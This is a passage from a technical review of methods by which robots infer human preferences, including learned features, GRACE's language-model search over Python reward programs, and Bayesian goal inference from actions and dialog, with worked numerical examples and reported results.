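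They used fixed settings in a study with 12 people, who taught the robot how heat should affect its distance from the stove and how sharpness should affect a utensil's distance from a person. Each set of 100 questions took eight to ten minutes. Participants then inspected the learned features on a screen and rated how well each matched their preferences, on a scale from 4 to 28. The average rating rose from 12.3 for the original features to 19.4 after 25 questions and 22.3 after 50, but only to 22.7 after 100, so about 50 questions seem to be enough. Participants didn't watch a robot act on the features, so the study doesn't show how well it would behave with them.

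People's preferences also varied. Seven of the 12 gave roughly the same rule for the stove, and the other five each had their own. One wanted the robot to stay further from a hotter stove unless it was holding a spatula.

### What each method keeps fixed

| Method | What stays fixed | What changes | What the person provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object Preference Adaptation | The networks for how objects affect motion | A few numbers for each object | One push |
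| GIFT | Features and weights | The labels of new objects | Nothing |
| Calibrated features | The original features and, once learned, the functions that reshape them | Feature values, as the context changes; weights, for a new set of preferences | Nothing for a new context; a few comparisons for new preferences |

Suppose three robots, each using a different method, have learned to carry coffee across a clear table, and someone then puts a laptop on the table. With Object Preference Adaptation, the robot ignores the laptop at first and avoids it after one push from a person. GIFT doesn't help, because training included no object that the coffee had to be kept away from. Calibrated features help only if distance to the laptop was already one of the robot's features.

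If the robots have already learned to avoid the laptop and someone replaces it with a phone, GIFT can handle the phone immediately. Object Preference Adaptation needs another push because the robot initially ignores the phone. If someone empties the cup instead, the robot with Object Preference Adaptation still takes the detour, while a calibrated laptop feature trained to distinguish full from empty cups lets the robot take the shorter path.

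Parts of these methods could work together. GIFT's relabelling works with any learned reward, including one whose features change with context. A language model could also give the phone the laptop's preference vector from the start, so a robot using Object Preference Adaptation would avoid the phone before anyone had to push the robot away.

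## Searching over reward programs and open-ended goals

Even when a language model writes the features, as in ALGAE and ELEMENTAL, the reward is still a weighted sum of feature counts, which doesn't depend on the order of events. Suppose someone wants a robot to open the red door before the blue one. Opening them in the wrong order gives the same counts for "opened the red door" and "opened the blue door", so no weights on those features can express the preference. An engineer who anticipated the preference could add a feature for the order.

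Some methods therefore drop the list of features and generate complete hypotheses about what the person wants, such as a program that computes the reward or a goal written in words. According to *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026), researchers in 2018 were already inferring rules about the order of events. Language models have since made it much easier to generate hypotheses.

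### Evolving a reward function

GRACE, which first appeared in October 2025, searches over reward functions written in Python. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, start with demonstrations and some bad trajectories, such as those of an agent that moves at random. The search has five steps:

1. A language model reads some of the demonstrations and writes several programs, each of which turns a state into a number.
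2. The software scores each program by how well it separates demonstrated states from bad ones.
3. It picks programs to revise, favouring those with high scores. The language model sees each program's code, some states it misjudged and the rewards it gave them, and rewrites the code.
4. The software keeps the 20 best programs, old or new, and returns to step 2, for up to 100 rounds.
5. If the reward needs more work, an agent trains on the best program. Its trajectories join the bad examples, and the search starts again.

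The score of a program r is

f(r) = average of log D(s) over demonstrated states + average of log(1 − D(s)) over bad states

D(s) = exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + π(a | s))

This is the classifier from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, with the program's output in place of a neural network's.

One of the paper's programs rewards an agent for going to an object. An early version counted any position next to the object as success, and a later version also required the agent to face it. Suppose a demonstration ends with the agent facing the object, a bad trajectory ends with the agent beside it but facing away, and π is 0.5 in both cases. A program that assigns a reward of 2 to both final states gets a score of −2.82. A program that assigns 2 to facing the object and −2 to facing away gets −0.31. The software picks programs with probability proportional to exp(f), where f is the score, so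 it is about 12 times as likely to build on the second program.

### How well the programs work

Sapora and colleagues first tested GRACE on 20 levels of BabyAI, a set of simulated grid mazes with written instructions. They wrote three of the levels themselves so that the language model couldn't have seen published solutions. They trained agents on GRACE's rewards, on the true rewards and on rewards from GAIL, an adversarial method that uses a neural network. The table shows how often the agents succeeded on some of the levels.

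| Level | True reward | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations | GRACE, 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| Open two doors | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| Open a door described by its location | 39% | 40% | 100% |
| Put an object between two others (new) | 9% | 1% | 9% |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 79% | 20% | 35% |
| Move two balls to opposite rooms (new) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
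| Several tasks with one reward | 95% | 31% | 92% |

GRACE matched or beat GAIL on all 20 levels, and matched or beat training on the true reward on 16. It can beat the true reward because its programs also reward partial progress, which makes learning easier. GRACE had an advantage over GAIL because its programs read the contents of each cell directly, while GAIL's network had to interpret a picture of the maze.

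The programs also gave every demonstrated state a higher reward than every bad one in held-out trajectories. But on the level with the matching key, the agent succeeded less than half as often when trained with these programs as when trained with the true reward. Separating good trajectories from random ones is a weak test of a reward, because an agent in training also reaches states that appear in neither set.

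MuJoCo is a physics simulator, and its tasks gave GRACE long lists of numbers instead of named objects. The scores are average total rewards.

| Simulated robot | True reward | GRACE with GPT-4o | GRACE with Qwen3-Coder-30B | GAIL, 200 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,106 | 2,056 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 2,229 | 1,982 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 6,085 | 5,521 |
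| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 5,921 | 6,521 |

GRACE fell behind on the humanoid, which has the longest state description. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model had trouble reasoning about so many numbers. Each task took about 2,000 calls to the language model.

The paper also tests GRACE on clock tasks in AndroidWorld, a simulated phone, with 12 demonstrations of setting a timer and eight each of starting and pausing a stopwatch. The programs separated good states from bad ones perfectly, but the roughly 800 bad examples came from other apps, so a program could have done much of this just by recognising the clock app. The paper averages the trained agents' success over the three tasks into a single curve, which doesn't show how well each reward worked.

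The timer program gives a reward of 0.2 for opening the timer tab, up to 0.7 more for correct digits, and 100 when the whole time is right. For a five-minute timer, the digits are 5, 0 and 0, so typing the first one gives a reward of 0.2 + 0.7/3 ≈ 0.43. The agent gets the 100 even if it never starts the timer.

### Reusing reward code

When one program had to cover several BabyAI tasks, the language model began to reuse its own functions. It wrote many new functions in the first ten rounds and few after that. At first it rarely used a function that summarises the goals, but it called this function often after reorganising the code in round 30.

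Sapora and colleagues reused the functions across tasks that all had demonstrations, including the three new levels. The held-out trajectories came from the same levels as the training ones. They didn't test whether the functions would help with a task nobody had demonstrated.

*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a permanent pool of reward functions and tracks how useful each one is. It needs a task description and a measure of success instead of demonstrations, and it reuses functions only between attempts at the same task. The reward is again a weighted sum, R = Σ wₖmₖ, where each mₖ is a function from the pool. The weights combine a language model's judgement with how closely each function's value followed the robot's performance during training. If every new version performs much worse than the best so far, it returns to the previous pool.

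On 17 simulated tasks, the method scored on average 25.2% higher than the best earlier method in locomotion and 6.6% higher in manipulation, although it came first on only six tasks. On three of these tasks, removing the pool lowered performance to 73.2% of the full method's, and replacing DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the older GPT-4o lowered it to 40.9%. A newer language model might therefore improve GRACE as well.

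### Proposing goals and filtering them

A reward program can score any behaviour, but sometimes a robot only has to work out what end result a person wants. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) studied this with a game called Block Words, in which someone stacks lettered blocks to spell a word while an observer tries to guess it. With 9 to 11 blocks, there are 145 to 807 possible English words.

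Checking every word after every move is slow, so their method keeps only a few guesses. After each move, it does four things:

1. It proposes N new words that complete the letters stacked so far, using statistics about which letters tend to occur together.
2. It gives each new word a weight: the joint probability of the word and the moves so far, divided by the probability of proposing that word. The division keeps easily suggested words from getting too much weight.
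3. It multiplies the weight of each older guess by the probability of the latest move under that guess.
4. It draws N guesses in proportion to their weights and drops the rest.

*Inverse planning* gives each move a probability proportional to exp(−βQ), where Q is the number of moves needed to finish the word when starting with that move. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found that β = 1 matched people best.

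In one scenario, the possible words include "take", "make" and "fake", and the person puts the M on the F. To keep the calculation small, suppose that before this move A, K and E are already stacked, the F is on the table and the M is on the T. There are eight possible moves.

| Word | Fewest moves needed | Moves needed after starting with M onto F | Probability of that move | Updated probability of the word |
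|---|---|---|---|---|
| take | 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 61% |
| make | 1 | 2 | 0.15 | 28% |
| fake | 1 | 3 | 0.06 | 10% |

The last column assumes the words started out equally likely. "Take" is now the best guess because someone spelling it would have to move the M off the T. Someone spelling "make" would have put the M straight on the A, and someone spelling "fake" wouldn't have covered the F. A method that only completes letters can't distinguish them, since "ake" fits all three words equally well.

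Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the method's guesses with those of 100 people over 16 scenarios, measuring overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. The method's overlap with people was 0.33 to 0.36, depending on N, compared with 0.31 for checking every word and 0.30 to 0.32 for proposals without inverse planning. The guesses of two groups of people overlapped by 0.44. These differences are small, but the method was much faster than checking every word. With two guesses, it took 0.08 seconds per move instead of 7.31, and it gave the correct word a slightly higher probability (0.177 compared with 0.153).

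The method's weakness is that it can't favour a word it hasn't proposed. When the word was "chump", both the method and most people missed it until the last move, because "jump" and "hump" were more obvious guesses. Checking every word gave "chump" a substantial probability two moves earlier.

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) also proposes hypotheses and weights them by probability, but its programs describe routines, such as waiting for a green light. The programs can predict what a person will do next, but they don't include a goal that a robot could plan towards.

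### Adding and removing goals in a conversation

People can also state what they want, though often vaguely. In *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a robot asks questions and keeps a list of possible goals in words. For each goal, a language model plays a person who has it, and the software calculates how likely that person would be to give the answer the robot received. The software then uses Bayes' rule to turn these likelihoods into probabilities for the goals.

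The list also contains an "unspecified goal", for which the language model simulates a person with no stated aim. If this becomes the most likely entry, the robot treats the list as incomplete and prompts the language model for new goals. For example, suppose the other goals are "cocoa" and "noodles", and the person says "I'd like something refreshing". If the likelihoods are 0.002 for cocoa, 0.001 for noodles and 0.004 for the unspecified goal, the unspecified goal gets 57% of the total, so the robot looks for other goals. In every round, the language model also removes goals that no longer make sense, and the software drops any that have stayed least likely for too long.

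Like the test based on β, this check can fail to detect a missing hypothesis when an existing one fits well enough. Someone who wants cake may say "something sweet", which also fits cocoa, so the robot may never consider cake.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on grocery shopping and on chores in a simulated home, with a language model playing the user. It did better than a version that asked a language model to pick the most likely goal instead of calculating probabilities. But human raters saw no significant improvement over a version that kept no list of goals and planned from the whole conversation.

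### What a larger set of hypotheses costs

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, measured what happens when a robot has to come up with the possible goals itself. Their robot helps a simulated person cook one of 30 recipes. It took an average of 1.92 unnecessary steps per meal when given the list of recipes and 4.90 without it. Asking roughly two questions per meal reduced the latter figure to 4.10 with a small language model and 3.12 with a larger one. Removing the list increased the unnecessary steps taken by Ma and colleagues' method from 4.98 to 13.44, although that method was at a disadvantage because it ignored the person's actions. However, once Ghose and colleagues' robot could ask questions, it identified the right recipe more often without the list (75%) than with it (64%).

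A short list of features rules out most rewards before the robot sees the person do anything. Without that list, the robot again faces the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found in unrestricted rewards. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) points out that many programs can describe the same demonstration, so a search among them needs a *prior*, a judgement made before seeing the evidence about which programs are plausible. In practice, the language model that proposes the programs supplies most of this prior, and GRACE's score has no term for plausibility.

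In the three-path example, "avoid the laptop" and "prefer long paths" explain the detour round the laptop equally well. A language model will probably propose the first explanation and may never propose the second. Suppose the robot initially considers the first 3,000 times as likely, but this person actually likes long paths. Each choice of C on the clear table is about nine times as likely under the second explanation as under the first, so four such choices would reverse the robot's conclusion. However, the robot can't learn the second explanation from any number of choices if the language model never proposes it.

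Zandonati and colleagues also use the demonstration to choose between programs. A vision-language model proposes programs that describe a task's goals and constraints, and a planner checks how sensible the demonstration would be under each. Programs that explain more of the demonstration score higher. Suppose only 2% of the ordinary ways to put a mug on a coaster keep it upright throughout. A demonstration that does so is then about 50 times as likely if the person wanted the mug upright as it is if they only wanted it on the coaster.

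The programs were tested in new layouts with new objects. After three demonstrations of simulated tasks about moving objects, the robot succeeded in 59% of new scenes, compared with 22% when the vision-language model worked without the planner's scores. On four longer tasks with demonstrations from a real arm, the figures were 57% and 10%. These figures measure whether the planned behaviour was correct and don't count dropped objects as failures. The language model's prior was therefore far from sufficient on its own.

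### Wrong weights and wrong programs

A wrong weight tends to cause small errors in many situations. If the robot's weight on length is 0.64 instead of 1.04, it predicts that people on the clear table will take path C 20% of the time instead of 10%. It predicts an average length of 5.35, while the demonstrated average is 5.1. The gap shows which weight is wrong and whether to raise or lower it, so a few more demonstrations, or a push, can correct it.

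An error in a program can stay hidden until the examples include a case the program doesn't cover. An early BabyAI program recognised only balls and keys, and treated any other object in an instruction as a key. Its average score on instructions about balls and keys could be perfect, even though it would send the agent to a key when the instruction named a box. Once a box appeared in the examples, the language model added a case for boxes.

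A wrong program can also produce correct behaviour by luck. Without the planner's scores, Zandonati and colleagues' system did not find the right program for any of the four real-arm tasks, but it still behaved correctly in 10% of the new scenes.

One of the main arguments for GRACE is that people can inspect a program before anyone uses it. They have to read the code itself, though, not just the comments. In the Hopper reward printed in the paper, a comment describes a bonus for negative values of the first two numbers in the state, but the code subtracts 2.5 for each unit below zero and 2 for each unit above. This program is also nearly a weighted sum of raw measurements, so writing it in Python didn't make it much easier to interpret.

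Repairing a program usually requires an example of the mistake. For the level with two doors, GRACE often wrote rewards that ignored their order. One likely reason is that it used only the last state of each BabyAI demonstration as a good example, and both doors are open by then. Sapora and colleagues say that a bad trajectory showing the wrong order easily fixes this, but someone has to notice the problem and supply the trajectory. They also suggest treating everything the agent does in training as a bad example. That takes no human effort, but once the agent starts opening the doors in the right order, its successes are also treated as bad examples.
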